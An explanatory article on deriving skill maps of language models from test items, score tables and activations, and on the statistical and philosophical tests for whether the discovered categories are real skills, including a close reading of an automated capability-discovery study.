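# Discovering a Language Model's Skills from Data, and Testing Whether the Discovered Skills Are Real

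## What is a skill map, and how can one be discovered from data?

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write answers, essays or code on request. People who build, buy or regulate these models want to know what they can do, and usually get separate scores for headings such as mathematics, coding and law. A skill map is a set of such headings with the model's score under each. In most skill maps, people chose the headings before they saw any results. A newer line of research derives the headings from data. Researchers give a procedure test questions, test results or readings from inside the model, and it returns groups that nobody specified beforehand. Establishing whether those groups are skills is a separate and harder problem.

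### Benchmarks, averages and headings

The scores come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a dataset paired with a scoring metric, under the definition used in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). The dataset consists of items, which are single questions or tasks. The metric turns the model's answer to each item into a number, most simply 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The benchmark's score is the average over its items, and the kind of figure reported in the news is an average over several benchmarks. For instance, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index built from nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general).

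Two models can reach the same average while failing on different items. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.6 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that spans 14 fields. The models scored 85.2% and 86.2% overall, but 61.9% and 81.0% on items about anatomical structures. On contract law, GPT-5.4 led by 88.9% to 77.8%. A weak model can even beat a stronger one on some topics. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) reports that Qwen3-0.6B, which scored only 24.5% overall, beat the larger Qwen3-1.7B on quantum mechanics by 56.5% to 34.8%.

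These gaps may be unreliable, because the slices appear to be very small. The anatomy figures match 13 and 17 correct answers out of 21, and the quantum mechanics figures match 13 and 8 out of 23. If so, each gap comes from only four or five items, and a search across many slices of that size will turn up some wide gaps by chance. Larger slices give firmer evidence. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) looked only at groups of at least 100 items and still found gaps of up to 20% between three models whose overall accuracies were within 0.4% of one another. Gemini 1.5 Pro was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. Averages do hide differences between models, but it is easy to overstate the size of any one difference.

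The traditional remedy is a hand-built taxonomy, a list or tree of skills that people write before looking at model results. An evaluator files each item under a heading and averages within headings. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties, drawing on psychology and neuroscience. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, go further, with 14 domains and 91 subskills in three layers that run from perception, attention and memory up to planning and moral reasoning. They took candidate abilities from psychology textbooks, sent ten research assistants through fifty years of literature, then merged, dropped and reworded the candidates to suit language models. (Fine motor control did not survive.)

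Fang and colleagues argue that benchmark scores are often "descriptive but not diagnostic". A model that fails a reasoning item may reason badly, or it may have lost track of a fact from earlier in the question. Their taxonomy names such possible causes. But its divisions come from human psychology, and a model's abilities might divide quite differently from a person's. Fang and colleagues also acknowledge that the way they built the taxonomy does not validate the dependencies it proposes between abilities.

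### Skill, topic, behaviour and propensity

A *skill*, or capability, is something a model can do reliably across varied tasks that call for it. A *topic* is what an item is about. Moayeri and colleagues distinguish "how" a model must operate to solve an item from "what" the item addresses. For example, a question about scaling a medicine dose to a child's weight and one about how much paint a wall needs have different topics, but both require proportional reasoning. A question about which organ makes insulin shares the dose question's medical topic but doesn't require proportional reasoning.

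A *behaviour* is anything a model observably does, whether or not it takes ability, such as refusing, apologising or writing at length. For example, a model might always pick the longest option on a multiple-choice test. It will score well if the right option is usually the longest, and the questions it gets right will all share that measurable feature. A method that groups items or outputs by a shared feature like this produces a *behavioural category*, which may or may not correspond to a skill.

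A *propensity* is how often a model does something, as opposed to whether it can. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it "tends" to do. It lists 28 propensities, including risk aversion, altruism and the need for power. An item from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) shows how a propensity differs from a skill. It offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A model may be able to calculate these averages correctly and still choose the certain $10.

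In the standard statistical model of test-taking, the chance of success on an item always rises with capability. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead use a hill-shaped curve, where success is most likely in a middle band, because a reckless model and a timid one both choose badly in the money example. A low score on a group of items can therefore mean that a model lacks a skill, or that it has the skill but a propensity is too strong or too weak for those items.

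### Four kinds of raw material

One source of data for a skill map is *tasks that a model invents*. Researchers ask a language model to write tasks for another model or for itself, then run the tasks and sort them by the skills they seem to require. The map can include skills that no existing benchmark covers, but it is limited by the tasks the inventing model can generate.

Another is *the text of questions and answers*, where the method infers from existing items what each one requires. Moayeri and colleagues had GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each of 46,000 items and name the skill behind every step. They reasoned that the skill often becomes visible only in the solution.

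*The table of which models pass which items* is a source of data that doesn't depend on the items' wording. Each row is a model, each column an item, and each cell a score. Items with similar columns are grouped together. Every benchmark run produces such data, but evaluators routinely discard it after computing the average, a practice that *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticizes. The paper's accompanying OpenEval archive holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

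The last source is *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes a text. Two items might belong together because they produce similar activations, even if the items themselves look different. However, a map made by looking inside a network does not always contain discovered skills. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025), for example, starts with ten abilities that people chose in advance. It disables selected parts of a model to see which of these abilities a benchmark relies on, and finds that benchmarks with similar labels rely on different mixtures of them.

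Methods can combine these sources. *TIDE* has a language model read the items and propose ways to divide them, without seeing any results, and then uses the score table to choose which division to keep.

### From items to named groups

Most methods that start from text follow roughly the same route. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, lay it out in four steps:

1. A language model reads each item and writes a short phrase for the capability it requires. The instructions tell it to leave out the item's specific content, which is an attempt to keep the topic out of the label.
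2. A second program turns each phrase into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that stands for a text, arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. One can think of the list as map coordinates, only with many more than two of them. The pipeline in *SkillEval* (2026) gave each of 13,276 skill phrases 768 coordinates.
3. A clustering procedure sorts the embeddings into groups by closeness, with no labels given in advance.
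4. A language model reads the phrases in each group and writes a name that covers them.

The usual clustering procedure is K-means. The user picks a number of groups, *k*, and the program places *k* centres among the points, often at random. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its assigned points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Zeng and colleagues try several values of *k* and keep the one that gives the tightest groups relative to the distances between groups. They then run K-means inside each group, which gives a tree with broad capabilities near the top and narrow ones further down.

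The researcher makes several choices in this procedure. One is *k*, and k-means returns that many groups from any data, even data with no natural clusters. The prompt in *SkillEval* asks for skill phrases of five to ten words and forbids any label that would fit more than 15% of the items, so it partly determines how fine the map is before clustering starts. Naming comes last, and a fluent model can find a plausible name for almost any handful of items, so a convincing name is weak evidence that the group is real.

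An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades or labels another model's answers, or compares two pieces of work. Discovered skill maps rely heavily on such judges, whose reliability depends on the question they are given. Moayeri and colleagues mixed the skills that GPT-4o had listed with randomly chosen wrong ones and asked three other models which were relevant. These judges accepted 94.1% of the listed skills, and they agreed with people 92.8% of the time in a smaller check. Judges are less reliable on finer comparisons. In *SkillEval*, a judge compared two sets of skill labels on 600 items, seeing each pair in both orders, and gave the same clear preference both times on only 357. The rest were ties or verdicts that changed with the order.

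### Six items and four models

A made-up example shows how much depends on the raw material. Four models, A to D, answer six questions.

| Item | Question | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator | What is the name for the top number of a fraction? | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Cake | Ann eats 1/3 of a cake and Ben eats 1/4 of what remains. What fraction is left? | fail | pass | pass | fail |
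| Pope | Which pope gave his name to the modern calendar? | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Weekday | If 1 March on the calendar is a Monday, what day is 1 April? | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Invention | In which country did people invent the magnetic compass? | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Turns | Your compass reads north. You turn right twice, then left once. What does it read? | fail | pass | fail | fail |

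Suppose first that we group the questions by wording. Their embeddings would probably put the two fraction problems close together, and likewise the two calendar problems and the two compass problems. K-means with *k* set to three would then return those pairs, and a language model would name them "fractions", "calendar" and "compass".

The items can also be grouped by results, ignoring their words. If a pass is 1 and a fail is 0, each item becomes a list of four numbers, one per model. Cake and Weekday are both 0, 1, 1, 0, while Numerator is 1, 0, 1, 0, which differs from them in two places. With *k* set to two, and Cake and Numerator as the starting centres, K-means groups Cake with Weekday and Turns, and Numerator with Pope and Invention. Someone reading the groups might call them "working through steps" and "recalling a fact". The centre of each group is the four models' pass rates on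 it, so the clustering produces the skill map along with the categories.

| Model | Fractions | Calendar | Compass | Recalling a fact | Working through steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% | 0% |

Models A and B look identical when the six questions are grouped by wording, with middling scores on every skill, but look like opposites when the same questions are grouped by results, even though only the grouping has changed.

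Groupings by wording and by model performance can differ just as sharply on real data. In *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering*, Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026) sorted one collection of questions into twenty groups by wording, and again into twenty by which models had given the better answers. The two groupings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.021, where 1 means they are identical and around 0 means they agree no more than chance. When the researchers used both kinds of evidence to form the groups, questions about the rates of chemical reactions were grouped with questions about tuning the properties of liquid crystals. According to a summary written by GPT-5.2 and checked by people, both sets are about how changing some parameter changes an outcome.

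Grouping items by models' results, rather than by wording, does not guarantee that the groups reflect skills. In the toy table, two items can match by luck because there are only four models. If every pass or fail were a coin toss, any given pair of items would match across all four models one time in sixteen. Six items make fifteen pairs, so we would expect about one perfect match by chance, and the table has two. Model A might also be able to work through steps but tend to answer immediately, in which case its 0% reflects a propensity rather than a lack of skill.

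Something like this happened with bAbI Task 15, which is meant to measure simple deduction from invented facts about which animals fear which: wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, what is Emily afraid of? *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* ran K-means on a compressed form of the score table and got three distinct groups. The right answer was "sheep" for all 240 items in one group and "wolf" for 326 of the 329 items in another. The groups were real regularities in how models had scored, but they followed the models' leanings towards particular animals, not deduction. Items grouped by results may therefore reflect a habit rather than a skill, just as items grouped by wording may share only a topic.

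## What would show that a discovered category is a real skill?

Suppose a clustering procedure groups forty test questions and a language model names the group "proportional reasoning". If the group reflects a real skill, a model that does well on these questions should also do well on new ones that need proportional reasoning, whatever their topic or format. Clustering can't establish this by itself, as statisticians knew long before anyone applied it to language models.

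### Clusters in data that have none

Because K-means returns groups from any data, people need some way to judge them. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed a score for how well each item fits where it has landed. For an item *i*, let *a(i)* be its average distance from the other items in its own group, and *b(i)* its average distance from the items in the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

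$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1. An item scores near 1 if its own group is much closer than any other, near 0 if another group is about as close, and below 0 if another group is closer. The average over all items measures the quality of the whole clustering, and researchers often choose the number of groups that maximizes this average.

In the toy table above, K-means used the results to sort the six questions into two groups, "recalling a fact" and "working through steps". We can measure the distance between two questions as the number of models on which their results differ. Cake has the same results as Weekday and differs from Turns on one model, so its *a* is 0.5. It differs from Numerator and Pope on two models and from Invention on three, so its *b* is about 2.33 and its silhouette is 0.79. The six silhouettes average 0.76,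 which is strong clustering by a common rule of thumb that sets the threshold at 0.7.

Shuffling each model's passes and fails among the six questions shows how often chance alone produces a split this good. Each model keeps its total score, but any connection between the models' results is now accidental. There are 14,400 equally likely arrangements. In 720 of them, or one in twenty, the best split into two groups has a silhouette score at least as high as the original, and in another 720 it scores 0.75. So shuffled data fairly often reach a silhouette score that sounds conclusive, at least with so few questions and models.

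Even so, shuffling is a weak test. Some questions are hard for every model, so a real table of results will tend to split into hard and easy questions. It will then show much clearer clusters than the shuffled tables, even if it contains no separate skills. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) calls this kind of comparison a "straw man", easy to reject and uninformative. A fair comparison needs simulated data that reproduce everything about the real data except the clusters.

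*Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering and assessing the number of clusters* (Hennig and Lin, 2015) compares a survey of 17,430 Americans' savings, income, education and other characteristics with 500 simulated populations that have no clusters. Standard advice would be to choose two groups, because that gave the survey its highest average silhouette. But with two groups, the survey did not score significantly better than the simulated populations. With three groups and with eight, it scored about 4.5 standard deviations above the simulated average. The survey therefore contained more clustering than the simulations produced, but choosing the highest raw silhouette gave the wrong number of groups. An equivalent test for a table of language models' results would simulate passes and fails using only each model's overall strength and each question's difficulty,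 then check whether the real groups are tighter than the simulated ones.

A cleverer clustering procedure would not remove the need for judgement. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered procedures that take the distances between items and return a grouping. He proved that none can meet three modest conditions at once:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same number, as in a change from metres to feet, leaves the groups unchanged.
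- *Richness*: for every possible grouping, some set of distances would produce it.
- *Consistency*: if items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart, the groups stay as they were.

A short argument shows the clash. By richness, some set of distances makes the procedure put all the items in one group; call these the "near" distances. Some other set, the "far" distances, makes it leave every item on its own. Now shrink all the far distances by a common factor until each is smaller than the corresponding near distance. By scale invariance, every item must still be on its own. But one could also have reached these small distances by starting from the near ones and moving the members of the single group closer together, so by consistency all the items must be in one group. Both results can't hold. (Forbidding the two extreme groupings doesn't help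 once there are four or more items, because the same clash arises between a grouping and any finer version of it.)

Critics of the theorem blame consistency. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, point out that the changes it allows can turn six clear clusters into three well-separated pairs. Three groups would then be the better answer, but consistency still requires six. They instead apply the conditions to a score for groupings, so that tightening a grouping must not lower its score, but another grouping may score higher. In this form all three conditions are compatible. Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018), in *Clustering Redemption*, require the groups to stay the same only if the best number of groups has not changed. A simple procedure that keeps joining the closest items then meets every condition. They prove the same for K-means only when the groups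 are similar in size and every item is more than five times as far from any other centre as from its own. Embeddings of test questions are unlikely to meet these requirements.

So the theorem means that someone has to decide what sort of grouping they want, but it doesn't show that clusters are unreal or that clustering is hopeless. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) lists thirteen properties that people might want clusters to have, some of which conflict. For example, clusters with clear gaps between them may contain items that are very far apart, and a few large clusters tend to be more stable than many uniform ones.

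### The lowest of 200 scores

Even when the groups are sensible, searching for a model's strengths and weaknesses produces apparent ones that aren't real. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% on every kind of question, and an evaluator sorts 5,000 items into 200 clusters of 25 and looks for the weakest cluster.

In any single cluster the model should get 17.5 items right on average, with a standard deviation of √(25 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 2.3 items. It will get 11 or fewer right only 0.6% of the time. But across 200 clusters, the chance that at least one scores this low is 1 − (1 − 0.006)²⁰⁰, or about 70%. The most likely lowest score is 11 out of 25 (44%), and the most likely highest is 23 out of 25 (92%). A skill map drawn from these results would show a large weakness and a large strength that the model doesn't have.

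If the evaluator now writes 25 new items for the worst cluster, the model's expected score on them is 70%, because the bad luck that made that cluster the worst does not carry over to them.

One remedy is to require stronger evidence when testing many clusters, and Zeng and colleagues' *EvalTree* includes significance tests for its categories. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of clusters. Here, a cluster would count as a weakness only if the model scored 8 out of 25 or lower. That prevents most false alarms, but it also misses real weaknesses. A model whose true accuracy on a cluster was only 50% would score that low about one time in twenty.

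Fresh items are a better remedy if the evaluator can get them. The evaluator uses the old results to choose a suspect cluster, then tests the model on, say, 100 new items from that cluster. In most such tests, a model that is 70% accurate will score between about 61% and 79%, and one that is 50% accurate will score between about 40% and 60%, so the two are easy to tell apart.

The bias is worse when the same passes and fails also determine the groups. K-means will group questions that a model happened to fail, so the group's low score is partly a result of the grouping. The evaluator has to assign the fresh items to groups by their wording or by other models' results, without looking at how the model did on them.

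### Construct validity

Testing a model on fresh items can confirm a weakness without showing which skill is weak. Psychologists have long had the same problem with qualities such as intelligence and anxiety, which they can't observe directly. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed the committee's most novel idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

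They distinguished four types of validity. A test has *predictive validity* if its scores forecast a later outcome. For a coding benchmark, that outcome might be whether software maintainers accept the model's changes. A test has *concurrent validity* if its scores agree with another measure taken at about the same time, and *content validity* if its items are a fair sample of the subject. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. It matters when no single outcome or list of topics can establish whether the test is valid.

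*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that language models present this case. People who want a model to do their taxes or teach their children care more about whether it can do mathematics than about its score on a particular mathematics benchmark, which is only a means of estimating that ability.

For Cronbach and Meehl, the evidence comes from a theory about how the quality relates to other things. Trochim, in *The Nomological Network*, explains their name for this web of relations as meaning roughly a "lawful network". Each relation is a prediction that could fail. For the forty questions labelled "proportional reasoning", the predictions might be these:

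- Accuracy hardly changes when someone rewrites the medicine-dose questions to be about paint.
- Adding another ratio to a question lowers accuracy more than adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length.
- Models that do well on the group also do well at reading map scales and converting currencies, even if the group contains no such items.
- Training on paint problems improves results on dose problems, but not on questions about which organ makes insulin.

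If several of these fail, the group probably isn't proportional reasoning, although the theory of proportional reasoning could also be wrong. Psychologists seem to find it easier to adopt the term "construct validity" than to test for it. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity, and that the validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

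Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, described a procedure for checking two kinds of validity. *Convergent validity* means that different methods of measuring the same quality agree. *Discriminant validity* means that measures of different qualities do not agree too closely. To check both, a researcher measures at least two qualities by at least two methods and correlates all the results.

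In this example with invented numbers, an evaluator gives fifty language models questions about ratios and about history, once as multiple choice and once with written answers. Each cell of the table shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across the models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| | Ratios, choice | History, choice | Ratios, written | History, written |
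|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios, choice | 0.92 | | | |
| History, choice | 0.81 | 0.90 | | |
| Ratios, written | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.91 | |
| History, written | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The diagonal shows how consistent each test is, measured for instance by comparing one half of its items with the other. These values are the highest in the table, as Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* notes they should be. But the two ratio tests correlate at only 0.48, while the multiple-choice ratio and history tests correlate at 0.81, so the scores depend more on the answer format than on the subject. Clustering these four tests would group them into "multiple choice" and "written answers", and repeating the clustering would produce the same groups.

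Discriminant validity is unusually hard to demonstrate for language models because larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so scores on nearly any two tests rise together. Kearns's statistical model is meant to separate the effect of size from the effects of particular capabilities.

### Six kinds of evidence

Some kinds of evidence that a discovered category is a skill are much stronger than others. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

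| Evidence | Example of a test | What could still explain a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible labels | Readers or an LLM judge agree that the name fits the items | A fluent name for an arbitrary group |
| Repeatability | The same groups return from another sample of the data | A shared topic, a habit, or an arbitrary but stable cut |
| Prediction on held-out items | The category's score forecasts new items better than the model's overall score | A quirk of the benchmark that the new items share |
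| Prediction on reworded or reformatted tasks | The forecast still works after changes of topic, wording and answer format | General strength that raises every score |
| Separation from other categories | The score improves a forecast based on all the other categories | Abilities that merely tend to come from the same training material |
| Response to intervention | Help or training aimed at the category changes its score and leaves others alone | Side effects of the intervention |

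The order is only a guide. For example, a category might be quite separate from all the others and still depend on one answer format.

*Labels* describe the questions, not the models. When judges accept a label, as they usually did for Moayeri and colleagues, they provide good evidence that the questions require the skill. Their agreement doesn't show whether models that fail one question under a label tend to fail the others.

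*Repeatability* exposes some false clusters. *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity* describes a test on points with no natural groups, using 20 random samples, each containing two thirds of the data. With both clustering methods, the only groupings that persisted were the trivial ones, a single group or every point on its own. But data without clusters can also give stable results. Hennig and Lin examined 180 days of dosage records from 314 methadone patients, along with simulated patients who had no real groups. A common standard accepts a clustering if its stability score is above 0.8, and simulated data split into two groups could pass it under all three clustering methods. Over the whole range of group numbers, the real patients' groups were no more stable than one would expect from the simulations. Stability can appear without real groups because a procedure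 that must split a long, even cloud of points in two may well cut it near the middle every time.

Testing on *held-out items* deals with the selection effect, provided that the category score is compared with the model's overall score. If a model is 70% accurate overall and 50% accurate in one category, the test is whether 50% predicts its accuracy on new items in that category better than 70% does. But new items from the same source often share that source's peculiarities. The "sheep" and "wolf" groups in bAbI Task 15 would probably pass this test, since models that lean towards an animal on the old items would lean the same way on the new ones.

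*Changes of wording or format* would catch that case, because one could replace the animals. They also catch errors unrelated to the ability being tested. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a model whose score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 47% after further training. The model often gave the right answer but kept writing, because a fault in the training had stopped it from learning where to end its text. When the researchers corrected the fault, without changing the training data, the score rose from 25.14 to 66.44, which was higher than before the extra training. A skill map based on the faulty run would have wrongly shown a severe weakness in every reasoning category.

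*Separation* matters most when scores on many categories rise and fall together. Suppose a model's scores on "proportional reasoning" and "unit conversion" each predict new results well, but adding the second score to the first doesn't improve the prediction. Then the data don't support counting them as two skills, even though they have different names.

*Interventions* go further than any of these because the researcher changes something and observes what follows. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models that handle images and video as well as text. They divided ten complex tasks into 46 steps. Before a given step, they gave the model correct answers, wrong answers or no answers to the earlier steps that the step depended on. On the steps they class as cognitive, the success rate rose from 0.41 without help to 0.72 with correct answers, so much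 of what looked like poor reasoning came from earlier mistakes. But on steps that involved space or time, 72–75% of the errors remained even when the model had correct answers.

However, *wrong* answers to the earlier steps also improved performance on the cognitive steps in ten of the twelve models. Hu and colleagues suggest that a false answer can still guide a model's reasoning. If so, part of the benefit from the correct answers may also come from the hint's structure rather than its content, which a test using only correct answers would not have revealed.

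Training a model on almost any set of questions will improve its results on those questions, so improvement alone does not show that the category is a real skill. The evidence is stronger if the improvement extends to tasks in the same category that look quite different, and if the same amount of training on another category does not produce it. Researchers can also intervene inside the network by steering its activations.

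### What it means to have a capability

It isn't obvious what all this evidence is evidence for. In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin draw on the philosophical literature about human abilities to propose, roughly, that a model has the capability to do something when it would reliably succeed if it tried.

The condition about trying separates failure from inability. A sleeping pianist still has the ability to play the piano. Likewise, if model A in the toy table would succeed when told to work through the steps, it has the capability on this account, despite its score of 0%. It is hard to say what trying means for a program. In practice, evaluators can give clear instructions, show worked examples or train the model briefly on the task. But each of these may also teach the model something, and at some point the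 evaluator is creating the capability instead of revealing it.

The reliability condition needs a threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks into three groups by the probability that a model solves them. The model has practically no chance of solving tasks in the first group. It sometimes solves tasks in the second, but a success there may be a lucky guess. Tasks in the third group have a probability of success above a chosen minimum, and only these count as within the model's capability.

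In a second experiment, Li and colleagues identified combinations of operations that a model handled poorly in competition mathematics, then trained it on examples chosen to match. The share of problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest, that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from zero to 26.67%. The training clearly helped the model find some solutions. But a model with only a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so the result does not show that the model can solve those problems reliably.

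Recent definitions also differ on which changes a capability should be stable under. Li and colleagues treat it as a "stable performance pattern across structured evaluation conditions", such as the type of task, the information provided and the form of the answer. Repeated failure on similar items shows a weakness, but a single failure shows little. Hu and colleagues define it as the probability of success when the researcher intervenes to set the answers to earlier steps.

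Consider a model that misreads charts but draws sound conclusions when someone gives it the correct numbers. Its consistent failure on chart questions would count as a weakness under Li and colleagues' definition. Hu and colleagues would rate its "natural" capability low and its "intrinsic" capability high. The natural score is enough for someone who wants to use the model to read charts, but someone who wants to improve the model also needs the intrinsic score, which shows that more practice in drawing conclusions would be wasted. A skill map should therefore make clear which of the two it reports.

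The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that many natural kinds are more than convenient lists because some mechanism holds their properties together. Robins have similar songs, diets and wing shapes because of common ancestry and interbreeding. No single feature is essential, so a robin with an unusual song is still a robin. Because of this mechanism, what we learn from ten robins is a fair guide to the eleventh. Things that weigh less than a kilogram have no comparable mechanism connecting them, so we would learn little about one of them by studying ten others.

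On this view, proportional reasoning would be a real skill in a model if its scores on problems about doses, paint and map scales were correlated because of a common mechanism, such as a shared computation inside the network. Disrupting that mechanism should then lower all three scores. The scores might also be correlated simply because textbooks teach these topics side by side. In that case, the correlation could disappear in a model with different training, and the category would reflect how textbooks group topics. Interventions are valuable because they can distinguish between these two explanations when correlations can't.

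Others think a category only has to be useful. Hennig distinguishes "realist" aims, such as finding groups that exist in the world, from "constructive" aims, such as dividing things up for a practical purpose. A company can benefit from dividing its customers into segments even if no gaps separate the segments. Hennig doubts that a division has special authority because it is "natural". He notes that people can define social classes by ownership, occupation, education or wealth, and that each definition has some claim to be real. In his view, researchers choose what kind of grouping they want, but observations they don't control still limit which groupings will work.

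A hospital choosing between two models could reasonably take the constructive view. It might group its questions by department, find that one model is better at cardiology, and use that model there. The groups need not be skills for this to work, but the scores must predict performance on next month's questions, so even the modest claim that the groups are useful requires success on held-out items. The hospital would need more evidence to assume that the same model could also explain heart disease to patients, or that training it on cardiology would improve its answers about kidneys. Those assumptions depend on what the cardiology questions have in common, and a useful grouping may not reveal that.

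## What does a model find when it invents tests for another model?

People often try a new language model on whatever comes to mind, and they find strengths and blunders that no benchmark covered. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, gave this job to a model. In their system, Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), a *scientist* model invents and scores tasks and a *subject* model attempts them. One model can play both parts. The versions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 that Lu and colleagues list with their code date from May and June 2024, so we can't infer much about current models from the scores. The method's problems, however, don't depend on the models' age.

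### From an archive to a written report

ACD repeats the first five of these steps thousands of times, then does the last two once:

1. The program keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with a few trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting word for word. In each round it shows the scientist a sample of the archive.
2. The scientist proposes a *task family*. This is a short Python program containing two related tasks, the instructions for each, and a rule that scores an answer 1 or 0. The rule can compare the answer with a fixed solution. If there isn't one, as with a short story, it can call on GPT-4o as an LLM judge.
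3. The scientist sees how the subject does on the draft and can revise it over up to five rounds, to correct mistakes or change the difficulty.
4. A novelty filter turns the family into an embedding and finds its five nearest neighbours in the archive. GPT-4o then decides whether the newcomer is "interestingly new", and the program discards it if not.
5. The subject makes five attempts, reasoning step by step before each answer. The family counts as a success if at least 60% of the attempts pass.
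6. A procedure called t-SNE flattens the embeddings into a two-dimensional picture, and a clustering procedure called HDBSCAN looks for groups in it. GPT-4o names each group.
7. The scientist picks out surprising successes and failures from each group and writes a report on the subject's strengths and weaknesses.

The scientist adjusts the difficulty as it goes, so unlike a benchmark score, a group's success rate (such as 90% on recipes) partly reflects how hard the scientist chose to make the tasks.

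### GPT-4o examines itself

In the main study, GPT-4o was both scientist and subject. The 5,000 rounds cost about $450, and 1,330 task families passed the novelty filter. ACD sorted these families into 25 groups. GPT-4o succeeded on every family in four groups (dialogue, legal texts, metaphors and recipes) but on only 54.8% of the 31 families in advanced mathematics.

About 20% of the scientist's proposals still passed the filter at the end of the run. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that ACD had not yet found everything GPT-4o can do. They may be right, but a scientist can also keep combining subjects and formats indefinitely without finding a new ability.

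Lu and colleagues paid people with chatbot experience to check the tasks. These raters judged 92.2% of them clear and valid, meaning the instructions made sense and fitted the capability the scientist had named. This is useful evidence that GPT-4o can write sensible tests, but it is the weakest kind of evidence in the ordering given earlier.

GPT-4o did surprisingly well on an origami task. It had to describe the result of folding a square of paper in half along each diagonal and then along each midline, unfolding it after each fold. It correctly answered that the paper would still be square, with creases in the shape of an asterisk that divide it into eight triangles. It is hard to see how a model could get this right without keeping track of the folds, unless it had read about this common starting pattern.

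In the most striking failure, GPT-4o had to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. It answered 10 instead of 12.

Lu and colleagues chose most of their showcase examples by hand. They had first asked the raters to mark surprising results, but the raters marked 37% of the tasks, and GPT-4o's own predictions of what people would find surprising were no better. GPT-4o may have remembered the answer to one of the hand-picked examples. Lu and colleagues describe it as a new variant of "Einstein's riddle", a logic puzzle about five neighbours, with 17 clues and no match online. But the version in their appendix has 15 clues, which match one for one those of a puzzle that *Life International* magazine printed in 1962. GPT-4o's answer is the one the magazine published the following year.

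In another success, GPT-4o had to identify a solid from its front, side and top views. It described a pyramid sitting flat on its base, 3 units high from base to apex and 5 units high in total, which is impossible. The views it was given have inconsistent heights.

Some of the printed answers seem to belong to different questions. In a second run, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist, GPT-4o was asked to make a cipher out of colour words and used animals instead. The paper presents this as a failure to follow instructions, but the animal cipher encodes the message correctly. In two of the same run's successes, GPT-4o analysed the invented language Ithkuil when asked about Lojban, and made a language for creatures called Chromavores when asked about the Resonants. Every family contains two tasks, so the paper most likely prints one task's instructions beside the other task's answer. The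 arithmetic failure could have the same cause, since 10 may be the correct answer to the other task in its family. Readers can check this in the logs that Lu and colleagues have published.

### How good was the grading?

A skill map made this way is only as good as its scoring. The raters also said whether they thought GPT-4o's answers were correct, and Lu and colleagues compared these opinions with the automatic verdicts:

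| | Scored correct | Scored incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Raters said correct | 72.2% | 6.4% |
| Raters said incorrect | 17.0% | 4.5% |

They summarize the agreement with an F1 score, which combines two proportions: how many of the answers scored correct were correct according to the raters, and how many of the answers the raters called correct the scoring accepted. Here it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 72.2}{2 \times 72.2 + 17.0 + 6.4} \approx 0.86$$

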